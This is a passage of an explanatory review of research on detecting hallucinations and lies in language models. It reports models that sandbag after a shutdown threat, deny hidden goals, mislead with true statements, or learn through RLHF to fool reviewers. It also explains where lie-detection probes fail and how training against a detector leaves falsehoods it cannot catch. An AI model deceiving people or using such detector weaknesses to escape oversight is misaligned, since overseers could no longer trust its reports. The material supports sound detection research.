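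An ordinary linear probe did better, scoring 0.64 to 0.69 within each task and 0.795 on all three together. But its score fell to 0.51 when the researchers trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, another question-answering data set. The activations came from the same Llama model throughout, so what the probe learned from natural errors didn't carry over to new material. The problem with the combined score arises when later researchers merge the tasks, since RAGTruth reported results for each task separately.

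Answer length is another cue. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer three sets of factual questions after seeing five example answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Averaging the length of ten answers to the same question, without considering their content, detected wrong answers nearly as well as semantic entropy did.

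| Natural errors by | Simple rule | AUROC of the rule | AUROC of the more complex method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (RAGTruth) | Flag the data task | 0.712 | 0.733–0.746 (ReDeEP) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average length | 0.721 | 0.773 (semantic entropy) |
| Mistral 7B | Average length | 0.713 | 0.732 (semantic entropy) |

When the prompt contained no example answers, the length rule did worse, scoring 0.680 for Llama and 0.645 for Mistral, while semantic entropy scored 0.760 and 0.712.

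Part of the length effect may come from refusals, which Janiak and colleagues counted as hallucinations. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris", and Llama declined to answer 692 of 3,610 questions in one set. But refusals can't explain the whole effect, because Mistral declined only 11 of 3,842 trivia questions and average length still scored 0.750 on that set. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others.

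Length is therefore a real sign of error for these two models under these prompts, unlike the image formats in GenImage. It is still a bad basis for a detector that has to work on other models or prompts. Such a detector would flag every answer from a more verbose model, even though extra length doesn't make a correct answer wrong.

Janiak and colleagues found that false answers in HaluEval are also longer. A detector trained on HaluEval could therefore learn only to flag long answers and still score above chance on natural errors. Its success would then look like evidence that fabrications resemble natural mistakes.

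### Training on fabrications and testing on other errors

A more direct test is to train a detector on falsehoods that researchers asked models to write, then apply it to falsehoods that no researcher requested. Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran this test on news in *Lost in Speech*. For the training data, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rewrite articles from Kazakhstani news outlets with invented details, contradictions or misleading changes of emphasis. The original articles served as the true examples, so authorship again predicted the label.

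The test set contained 290 false stories that a Kazakhstani fact-checking organisation had debunked and 290 genuine articles on similar topics. The detectors received only the text, without sources to check it against. Their macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false and true items, was between 0.82 and 0.88. People had written the false stories, so a detector that had learned only to recognise machine text should have done badly.

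The researchers also found signs that the Russian-language detectors responded to machine style as well as to falsehood, and the influence of style varied from one detector to another. Detectors trained on the same data can therefore differ in how much they rely on machine style, and a user couldn't tell from a good score on fabrications how much a particular detector did.

Even the good scores on real misinformation have other possible explanations. The researchers held out the genuine test articles from the same collection as the true training articles, but the false stories came from elsewhere. A detector could learn to recognise reporting from the outlets in that collection and flag everything else. In the Kazakh test, 225 of the 290 false stories were also machine translations from Russian, while none of the genuine articles were. The false stories were rumours circulated by people rather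 than errors made by language models, so the study tests the effect of authorship better than it tests transfer to natural model errors.

*HalluGen* (2025) reports a test on models' own errors, but these models restore degraded images. A detector trained on artificial errors reached an AUROC of 0.91 on new artificial errors that contradicted the input, 0.77 on those consistent with it, and 0.73 on the restoration models' real output. Training on artificial errors helped the detector catch real ones, though less than its scores on artificial errors suggested. The test doesn't show whether the same holds for text.

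### HalluPeer's twenty errors

The strongest results in favour of synthetic training data come from work on peer review. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) started with human-written reviews of papers submitted to two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters altered individual sentences so that they misrepresented the paper under review, for example by changing a number or crediting a result to the wrong method. A copy of the same model, fine-tuned to tell the altered reviews from the originals, achieved an F1 score of about 0.90 on whole reviews.

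Lin and colleagues tested whether the detector had merely learned patterns specific to Qwen by having a Mistral model and a Llama model insert errors in new test sets. The detector's F1 score rose or fell by no more than about two points. The researchers conclude that it recognises inconsistencies in meaning and doesn't exploit superficial features of the text.

The test rules out a heavy dependence on features peculiar to Qwen. But all three models were editing human text, and machine-edited sentences may share features whichever model does the editing. RoBERTa, after all, recognised text by five unfamiliar models with hardly any loss in performance. The missing control is a set of reviews in which a model rewords sentences without changing their meaning. The procedure for building HalluPeer produced some such sentences, when an attempted error failed to change the meaning, but discarded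 them.

A second test resolves much of this objection. Two experts compared 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS reviews with the reviewed papers and, without seeing any detector's output, found 20 reviews containing hallucinations. In related examples from the same conference, one reviewer wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, and another wrote that a method minimises a quantity that it maximises. The detector, trained only on altered ICLR reviews, flagged all 20 reviews with hallucinations and 22.1% of the rest.

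Lin and colleagues treat the reviews as human-written, so these are mistakes by people, not language models. That makes the test more informative about authorship, because a detector of machine edits wouldn't be expected to single out those 20 reviews. But the test doesn't show whether the detector would catch an AI reviewer's errors, which is the use that motivated the benchmark.

Catching 20 out of 20 cases doesn't establish that a detector catches everything. The 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 83% to 100%, because a detector with a true rate of about 83% would still catch all 20 cases 2.5% of the time. The test also scored whole reviews, so a flag counted as a catch even if a different sentence in the same review triggered it.

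The false alarms matter more in practice. The detector flagged 252 of the 1,141 reviews in which the experts had found no hallucination, so its precision was

20 / (20 + 252) = 7.4%

Someone checking the flagged reviews would find an error in about one in fourteen. In a separate check, the researchers ran a detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and inspected 200 of the passages it flagged. Eleven (5.5%) were hallucinations, a similar rate. The detector could still save work by narrowing 1,161 reviews to 272, but its flags alone could not show which reviews were wrong.

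Training on the inserted errors also accounts for only a small part of the result.

| Detector | Reviews with errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 |

The same Qwen model caught 19 of the 20 errors before any training on HalluPeer. The one extra error it caught after training could easily be luck. The 85 fewer false alarms are better evidence that the synthetic data helped, since the detector did not miss more errors as a result. Claude missed three errors but raised only three false alarms, for a precision of 85%. On this task, using a stronger model as the judge improved precision far more than training on fabricated errors did.

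The false positive rate is also higher here, at 22.1%, than on HalluPeer's own NeurIPS test set, where the published precision and recall imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 13% of unaltered reviews. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues built the benchmark only from reviews that agreed with the conference's summary of the reviewers' opinions. Ordinary reviews are more varied, and some repeat exaggerated claims from the paper under review, which the detector can wrongly flag as the reviewer's errors.

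### Errors that nobody dictated

PsiloQA uses a semi-natural method that falls between fabrication and ordinary use. Models received questions whose answers are in a known passage, but not the passage itself. They had to rely on stored knowledge and often made errors, which could then be marked using the passage.

This method avoids the two main problems with HaluEval. The model receives the same instruction whether its answer turns out true or false, and it writes both kinds of answer itself. Its prompt also contains no correct answer that it could alter slightly to make a false one. The method is easy enough to apply to many models that PsiloQA could include eleven.

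The conditions still influence which errors appear. A model that isn't given the passage mostly makes errors that come from missing information. It cannot misread a document it never received, and misreadings are the kind of error recorded in RAGTruth. This difference may partly explain why Itkin's detector transferred poorly between the two datasets, even though neither contains falsehoods written on request.

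HaluEval also has a natural portion, which receives much less attention than its fabrications. Li and colleagues collected 5,000 answers that ChatGPT gave to general requests and had three people label each one. They found hallucinations in 977 answers (19.5%). Since ChatGPT wrote all the answers under ordinary instructions, a detector can't pick out the hallucinations by recognising a different author or the effects of an instruction to lie. But the researchers kept only the requests for which three of ChatGPT's answers differed most, so the collection favours unstable guesses over misconceptions that ChatGPT repeats every time.

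ChatGPT itself classified 79.4% of these answers correctly, but labeling every answer true would have scored 80.5%. On the fabricated question-answering pairs, its accuracy was lower, at 62.6%, but guessing would have scored only 50%. Training a detector on HaluEval's fabrications and testing it on these 5,000 answers would change the kind of error but not the model that wrote the text. The kinds of question would also change, so a poor score would need to be compared with that of a detector trained on natural errors from the same requests.

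AuthenHallu takes its examples from real conversations between people and language models. Nobody withheld a document or chose questions to cause mistakes, so such data are the closest match to the inputs a deployed detector will receive. However, finding and labelling enough errors is difficult. In the HalluPeer test, two experts had to check 1,161 reviews against technical papers to get 20 positive examples, whereas a model can write 20 fabrications in a minute or two.

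## Whether a detector trained on one kind of lie catches another

A detector that has learned to recognise missing knowledge may catch DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays for Adam Kalai but miss a model organism's denial that it knows its user's gender, because that model does know it. A detector that has learned to recognise a conflict between what a model represents and what it writes may catch the denial but miss the birthdays, along with any misconception the model represents as true.

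A judge that checks statements against its own knowledge can catch both natural errors and lies if they concern facts about the world. EleutherAI, an AI research group, built one for Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026. A small Qwen model answered the user's question without seeing the other model's reply, listed the claims in that reply, and then judged whether any were false or misleading. Its AUROC averaged 0.926 on the validation data. Adding internal signals from the model that wrote the reply raised this only to 0.945.

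The method has less evidence to use when a model lies about itself. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They apparently used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's, since whether the small Qwen model could answer a question predicted the label even better (about 0.82). The judges performed at chance on denials that didn't involve a factual question. To catch those, a detector probably needs the writing model's activations or its answers to further questions.

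### Three views of what lie detectors learn

On one view, a model represents its own dishonesty in much the same way whatever it is lying about, and a good detector can detect this general signal. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) found early support for this view in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on a model's activations when it was instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in more realistic situations. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probes reached AUROCs above 0.96 on cases such as concealed insider trading, but also flagged some completely honest answers. Cooney and colleagues later traced part of one headline figure to a calibration error.

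Hopkins and colleagues conclude instead that detectors learn surface features of each setting, such as a reply that agrees with the user or claims to lack an ability. Natarajan and colleagues argue that probes do detect an intention to deceive, but that there are several such intentions. They advise companies to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each.

These views predict different results on an unfamiliar kind of lie. If all lies share a general signal, training on some kinds should help with all the others. If detectors learn features of the setting, training should help only where the new setting resembles an old one. If there are several signals, a probe built for that kind of lie should beat a generic one, but the user has to know which kind to expect.

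### Training on half the kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one kind of lie catches another in August 2026, using about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They devised 12 settings that put models under pressure to lie. In one, a model threatened with shutdown for playing chess too well chose a weak move, then claimed it was the best available when asked. In another, worked examples taught the model that a star marks the correct answer. The model then chose a starred wrong answer and defended it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star.

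The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant had lied. They trained on half the kinds of lie and tested on all of them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning.

Detectors transferred only between similar settings. A detector trained on one type of lie, in which a model falsely claims to lack an ability, did well on the deliberately weak chess moves. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and those trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. If the detectors had learned a general concept of lying, they probably wouldn't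 have learned it so quickly and then failed on the next kind of lie.

In the published examples of the star setting, only the dishonest conversation contains a star. If most pairs look like this, a detector might have learned just to detect the star, which would be enough to score well on these pairs but would not help it recognise flattery.

Larger models did much better without any detector training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when it was just asked about lying. A capable model can therefore recognise many kinds of lie from a conversation, but the result isn't directly comparable with those of the Gemma detectors. Hopkins and colleagues describe Qwen as identifying its own deceptions, so the two models probably judged different conversations. In one setting the prompt also told the model to lie, and a judge that sees the whole prompt can read that instruction.

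### When the label may be wrong

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure, and each casts doubt on some of the labels.

A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star setting, one process may pick the starred option while another writes a plausible explanation from the content of the question. The explanation is then false, but the model isn't hiding anything, and training can't teach it to report a cause it can't access. Consistent with this, models were better at judging a transcript as an outsider than at answering questions about their own conduct. The researchers did not examine the models' internals to confirm this account.

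Some lies may also be reflexes. A model that is unsure of its answer may switch to the user's opinion because of how the question was framed, without representing that opinion as false. When GPT-5 reviewed cases in which a model seemed to favour text presented as its own, 46% of the labels changed.

As Smith and colleagues argued, a prompt may change what the model believes. A detector trained on such cases, for example a model playing a company spokesperson, would learn to recognise a change of role.

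If these explanations are right, even a perfect lie detector would score badly on parts of this test. But they don't show that the fine-tuned detectors work, because a detector that scores 0.95 on unreliable labels has learned to predict those labels, including the wrong ones, from something other than lying. It is hard to judge how unreliable the labels are because the human check was small. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the kind of lie, in samples of ten or fewer.

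### Denials that sound honest

Kretschmar and colleagues had already found poor transfer when they published Liars' Bench in November 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as 72,863 lies and honest answers by four open models, divided into seven data sets. On most of these sets, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions had a balanced accuracy near 0.5. A language model acting as judge did best overall but couldn't detect the lies in the hardest set, where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere.

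On this set, the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, got much the same result with a Mistral model. A standard probe trained on other lies scored 0.13 or 0.14, while one trained on half of this data set scored about 0.95 on the other half. The scores far below 0.5 mean that these probes consistently ranked honest answers as more suspicious than lies, whereas a probe that found nothing would score about 0.5.

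Wording alone could produce this. In Llama's data, 125 of the 139 lies deny having knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. The formula for a detector that recognises only the writer also works for one that recognises only denials:

AUROC = ½ + ½(125/139 − 135/2,000) = 0.916

A probe that treated every such denial as a sign of honesty would therefore score 1 − 0.916 = 0.084, close to the benchmark's 0.12, whether or not it had learned anything about lying. A probe whose training lies were mostly confident false claims may well classify "I don't know" as honest.

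A probe's score also depends on the layer it is trained on. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the middle layer of the Llama model, it scored 0.936 on this set, but it still caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

EleutherAI saw similar reversals after the competition. Each of the five probes it retested scored significantly below chance on at least one unfamiliar data set. A user could correct a reversed probe by flipping its scores, but would first need labelled lies of the new kind to detect the reversal.

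### A probe for each kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues looked for a way to choose the right probe in advance. They take a plain statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and cut it off before it becomes true or false. The model processes this fragment twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. Since the fragment is the same both times, the difference must come from the instruction.

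In one study, researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts for only 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than subject matter. But an instruction to be deceptive may also prompt the model to play a role, and a probe could be responding to that instead. The generic probe did flag many harmless pieces of fiction.

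The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, hoaxes and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten data sets of answers from a Gemma 2 model.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to deceive | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe for all ten data sets | 0.721 on average |
| Best of the 16 for each data set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 on average |
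| Trained on the data set itself | at least 0.993 on nine of ten |

The last row shows that Gemma's activations contained a usable signal in nearly every data set, but a probe trained on a different data set usually missed most of it.

The 0.797 score is partly the result of choosing the best probes after seeing their scores. To check how much was luck, the researchers picked the best probe on half of each data set and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, against 6.25% expected by chance, so some probes do suit certain lies. The researchers also tested the probes on new examples of each kind of lie. The probe built for a kind ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, against about three expected by chance, and beat the generic probe on 12.

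That is limited support for matching. Many of the probes did well on some kinds of lie, such as evasion and forgery, and the scores of six probes rose and fell almost together. Natarajan and colleagues concede that part of what they measured may have been a shared signal of deceptive intent. The results fit a handful of overlapping signals better than either one signal or sixteen. Matching also offers no protection against a kind of lie nobody thought of. When Cooney and colleagues tried these more varied instructions on a broad set of prompted lies, the probe's median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

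### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared four detectors in a paper published in June 2026. The Apollo probe uses the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and reads activations during the answer. The new Did-You-Lie probe reads activations when the model replies "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it has just lied. The Unrelated Questions detector prompts the model with 50 yes-or-no questions on topics outside the conversation and looks for a pattern in the probabilities the model assigns to each reply. The fourth detector is GPT-5.5 Pro, which judges the conversation together with the model's written reasoning.

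All four detectors did better on prompted lies about trivia the more capable the model was, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers then tested the detectors on 13 model organisms, versions of two Qwen models that they had trained to hide a behaviour. Some invented citations on AI safety, for example, and some deliberately did badly at mathematics. The researchers asked each model about its hidden behaviour or, as a control, about behaviours it didn't have.

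| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These falls occurred when the kind of lie changed but the model stayed the same. The three detectors had been trained on prompted lies about simple facts and were tested on denials of a trained behaviour. The researchers trained them afresh on every model, including each organism, so the falls are not failures of cross-model transfer, and neither misaligned coordinates nor an unfamiliar writing style can explain them.

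Such denials differ in both subject and origin from the lies used to train the detectors. To separate these two effects, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to give an ordinary model the hidden gender behaviour. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still scored near chance, so they failed to detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy on the trained model organisms.

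The threshold also accounts for part of the drop. The Apollo probe's AUROC was still 0.75, but a threshold set on ordinary answers worked poorly on the trained lies.

GPT-5.5 Pro did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the design of the test favoured it. The researchers had trained the organisms to reason openly about their hidden behaviour, and they kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of the belief. A judge that relies on reasoning would be least useful for a model that left its belief out of its reasoning, and the test excluded such models.

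### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Models that lie outside a laboratory usually do so without being instructed to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of scenarios, each with a fact and a question about it. Some included an instruction to deceive, while others only gave the model a reason to. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on the instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.893 on the spontaneous ones, not far below the 0.934 of a probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies.

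Luikham also compared the activation directions that separated honest from deceptive answers in each case. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.52 for invented facts and 0.44 for omissions, so the two forms of deception appear to share a component in this model.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a worse result. Its detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception by the same models. One likely reason is that spontaneous cases were rare: 271 of the smaller Llama model's 2,979 deceptive test responses and 122 of the larger one's 2,928. If they were as rare in the training data, a detector could score very well on that data while ignoring spontaneous deception. Transfer was probably also easier for Luikham's detectors because both sets of scenarios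 were built the same way, with the true fact stated in the prompt.

Both results favour training on spontaneous lies where possible, although these are harder to collect and label.

### Does the model believe what it denies?

Fine-tuning might teach a model organism to give its denial as a fixed response, or make it believe the denial. In either case the denial isn't a lie, and a detector would be right not to flag it.

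Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms from earlier research and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs necessary for lying. The creators of three families had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One group wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." A model trained to treat its user as female assumed the user was male in 23% of the new situations Cooney and colleagues tried. The limited evidence of these beliefs makes both the earlier successes and the earlier failures of lie detectors hard to interpret.

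The researchers' own model organisms, trained to hold a belief about gender, acted on that belief in 60% of new situations when built on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The researchers would not expect 100%, because many of the tasks could be answered without assuming a gender. But this kind of verification is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states requires detecting the lie by some other means. Every verified test set therefore consists of lies that at least one method can catch.

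The best evidence for a general signal comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who reused seven of these organisms in October 2026. They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Most of the falsehoods contradicted something stated earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so they didn't have to establish what a particular model believed. Their main probe reads several layers and many tokens at once. They trained it separately on each organism's activations and asked that organism about hidden goals it did or didn't have.

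| Model organism | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight organisms | 0.904–0.997 |
| Treats the user as a man | 0.83 |
| Treats the user as a woman | 0.81 |
| Underperforms at mathematics | 0.63 |

A probe trained mostly on open contradictions had learned something that also applied to denials of hidden goals, where the conversation contains no contradiction. This is hard to explain if detectors learn only the surface features of each setting.

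Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so the good results may not be due entirely to the probe. The models seem to make the information available when asked, much as Qwen3-235B did for Hopkins and colleagues. The test also kept only lies that were visible in the organisms' reasoning, although the probe didn't see that reasoning.

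More training data helped Hollinsworth and colleagues on another test, in which probes monitored AI agents secretly carrying out a second task. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Hopkins and colleagues that more varied data didn't help, because Hollinsworth and colleagues varied only the number of examples and drew on all 28 sources at every size. They also trained a probe on fixed activations, while Hopkins and colleagues trained the model's own answers.

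They suspect that the organism with the low score doesn't believe, when asked, that it underperforms at mathematics. When they placed an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The example may have reminded the model of its goal, but it also made the denial contradict something in the conversation, and the probe had mostly trained on contradictions of that kind. They found further support with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Independent evidence of this kind is necessary because a researcher who explains every missed lie as a missing belief can never find the detector at fault.

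Belief may also depend on the role a model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth organism to steer business customers, but not free users, towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. With a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. With a free user, it caught only 2% of the same denials, perhaps because the model represents itself as having no hidden goal in that role.

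### Attempts to make detectors transfer

The simplest fix is to vary the style of the training text. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when similar material was written in a different style. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the change in style alone reduced the probes on the largest model to chance. After Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that were not in that data. They still failed to transfer between different domains of deception, so varying the style fixes little beyond the probes' dependence on style.

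Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove features specific to one setting. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception by the same Llama model. They split the model's activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. For each component, a language model read the examples at either end, described how they differed and rated how well that difference would apply in other settings. The researchers then retrained the probe on the 19 top-rated components.

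The detector's AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing the components using labelled examples from the new setting gave scores of 0.929 and 0.832. The role-play data therefore contained directions useful for detecting sandbagging, but the language model couldn't pick them out from their descriptions.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a different approach that doesn't train on lies. A model plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction, and a statement's score is its position along that direction. The deceptive characters mislead by controlling what they disclose, and Al Zami and colleagues found that the direction did badly on the denials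 of knowledge in Liars' Bench. In November 2026 they published a version with ten more characters, four of whom falsely claim not to know things.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the new direction averaged 0.916 across data sets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one data set and tested on the others. On a Qwen model, the direction scored 0.453, worse than the probes' 0.559, and it still fell short after the researchers got Qwen to stay in character more often.

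| Repair | What was new at test time | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied styles (Kumar) | Writing style | about 0.5 on the largest model | 0.979–0.983 |
| Selected components (Yoo and Skapars) | Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 |
| Selected components (Yoo and Skapars) | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Persona direction (Al Zami and colleagues) | Kind of lie, Llama | 0.732 | 0.916 |
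| Persona direction (Al Zami and colleagues) | Kind of lie, Qwen | 0.559 | 0.453 |

The persona direction's success on Llama is less impressive than it looks. Al Zami and colleagues also trained a probe on all the other data sets together, instead of one at a time. With the denials of knowledge excluded, this probe scored 0.915 and the persona direction scored 0.917. On those denials, the persona direction mainly followed the wording. When the researchers compared only lies and honest answers with identical wording, it scored 0.721, which is within the range that random directions reached.

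For such cases, they built a second direction from the definition of a lie about knowledge. They gave the model 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denial after each. The difference in average activations between the two sets should reflect whether the model knows the answer. This direction scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral on identical denials, both above the random range. It was barely above that range for Qwen and not above it for Gemma, whose test contained only 34 lies.

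None of these methods is ready for uses that tolerate few false positives. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. On eight data sets from Aletheia's Quest, the two directions combined averaged 0.657, compared with 0.784 for an ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions.

### Misleading without a false statement

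Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a car has ever been in an accident, and it replies that the car passed its inspection last month. If the car did pass but was in a serious accident a year ago, the reply is true but misleading, so a detector that flags only false statements would miss it.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceived with misleading truths, especially after seeing a few examples. Probes trained on true and false statements were significantly worse at detecting these replies than at detecting lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading truths from their definition to keep labels clear. EleutherAI expects the gap to matter more as models take on long tasks, where a model can deceive by leaving things out of a report.

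Luikham's experiment suggests that omissions can be detected from a model's activations, but that instructed examples are poor training data for detecting them. A probe that classified answers as inventions, omissions or honest identified 77% of spontaneous omissions when trained on spontaneous deception. When trained on instructed deception, it identified only 39% of them and 16% of spontaneous inventions.

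Labelling is a further obstacle because every answer leaves something out, and someone has to decide which omissions matter. The language model that labelled Luikham's data sometimes marked a response as an omission for not repeating every detail in the scenario, even though it contained everything the user had asked for.

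## What happens when falsehoods are selected to pass the detector

The tests described so far were run without first removing the falsehoods that the detector could catch. Once a company discards flagged answers or trains its model on a detector's classifications, the detector's recall on ordinary errors no longer indicates its recall on the falsehoods that remain.

Training a model to please or persuade people may have a similar effect, because falsehoods that convince a reader may also be harder for a detector to catch. A company might also train with one detector and check the result with another. Researchers have run experiments on persuasion and on training with a detector, but how well the second detector would work is still mostly a matter of inference.

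### How selection lowers recall

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are false. Eighteen are errors such as wrong dates, which a detector catches 95% of the time. The other two are errors such as misattributed quotations, which it catches 45% of the time. On average it catches 17.1 + 0.9 = 18 of the 20, so its recall is 90%.

The company then reinforces only the answers that pass the detector, and the model learns to give each kind of answer in proportion to how many of that kind passed.

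| | Wrong dates | Misattributed quotations | Recall on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| After one round | 0.9 | 1.1 | 67.5% |
| After two rounds | 0.045 | 0.605 | 48% |

The unchanged detector's recall falls because misattributed quotations now make up most of the falsehoods. Further rounds of selection would bring recall closer to 45%.

The size of the fall depends on how unevenly the detector catches falsehoods. If c is the chance of catching a particular falsehood and R is the average of c, then recall on the survivors is

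R₁ = R − Var(c) / (1 − R)

In the example, the variance of c is 0.0225, so recall after selection is 0.9 − 0.225 = 0.675. If the detector had the same 90% chance of catching each falsehood, the variance would be zero and recall would stay at 90%.

The example assumes that no new kind of falsehood appears, that the catch rate for each kind stays the same, and that nobody retrains the detector. It also assumes that the detector passes every true answer and that nothing else in training favours falsehoods. Under these assumptions, selection cuts the share of false answers from 20% to 2.4% after one round and 0.8% after two, although the few that remain are harder to catch.

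The result is very different if the training also rewards falsehood. Suppose reviewers like confident answers, so that an unflagged falsehood gets three times the reinforcement of a true answer. Wrong dates still die out, because 3 × 0.05 is less than 1. But misattributed quotations grow by a factor of 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 per round relative to true answers. After ten rounds, nearly four in five answers would be false, and the detector would miss more than half of the false ones.

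### Text trained to convince people

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer convincing wrong answers, the training rewards such answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose from 41–47% to 65–70%, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30% to 48%. The models' accuracy barely improved. The researchers also tested a type of probe that had reached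 an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on the errors of a model trained with RLHF.

The story experiment had serious flaws, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll showed in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions, and the reward model received no story. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing but had little chance of making them more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only one of the two reward models used for the stories and did not repeat the human reviews. When they gave the newer model the shortened stories,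 accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original experiment. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result.

The probe's failure is also hard to interpret because one model had learned to insert flaws on cue, whereas the other may not have represented its errors as errors. That difference could make a probe fail even without selection.

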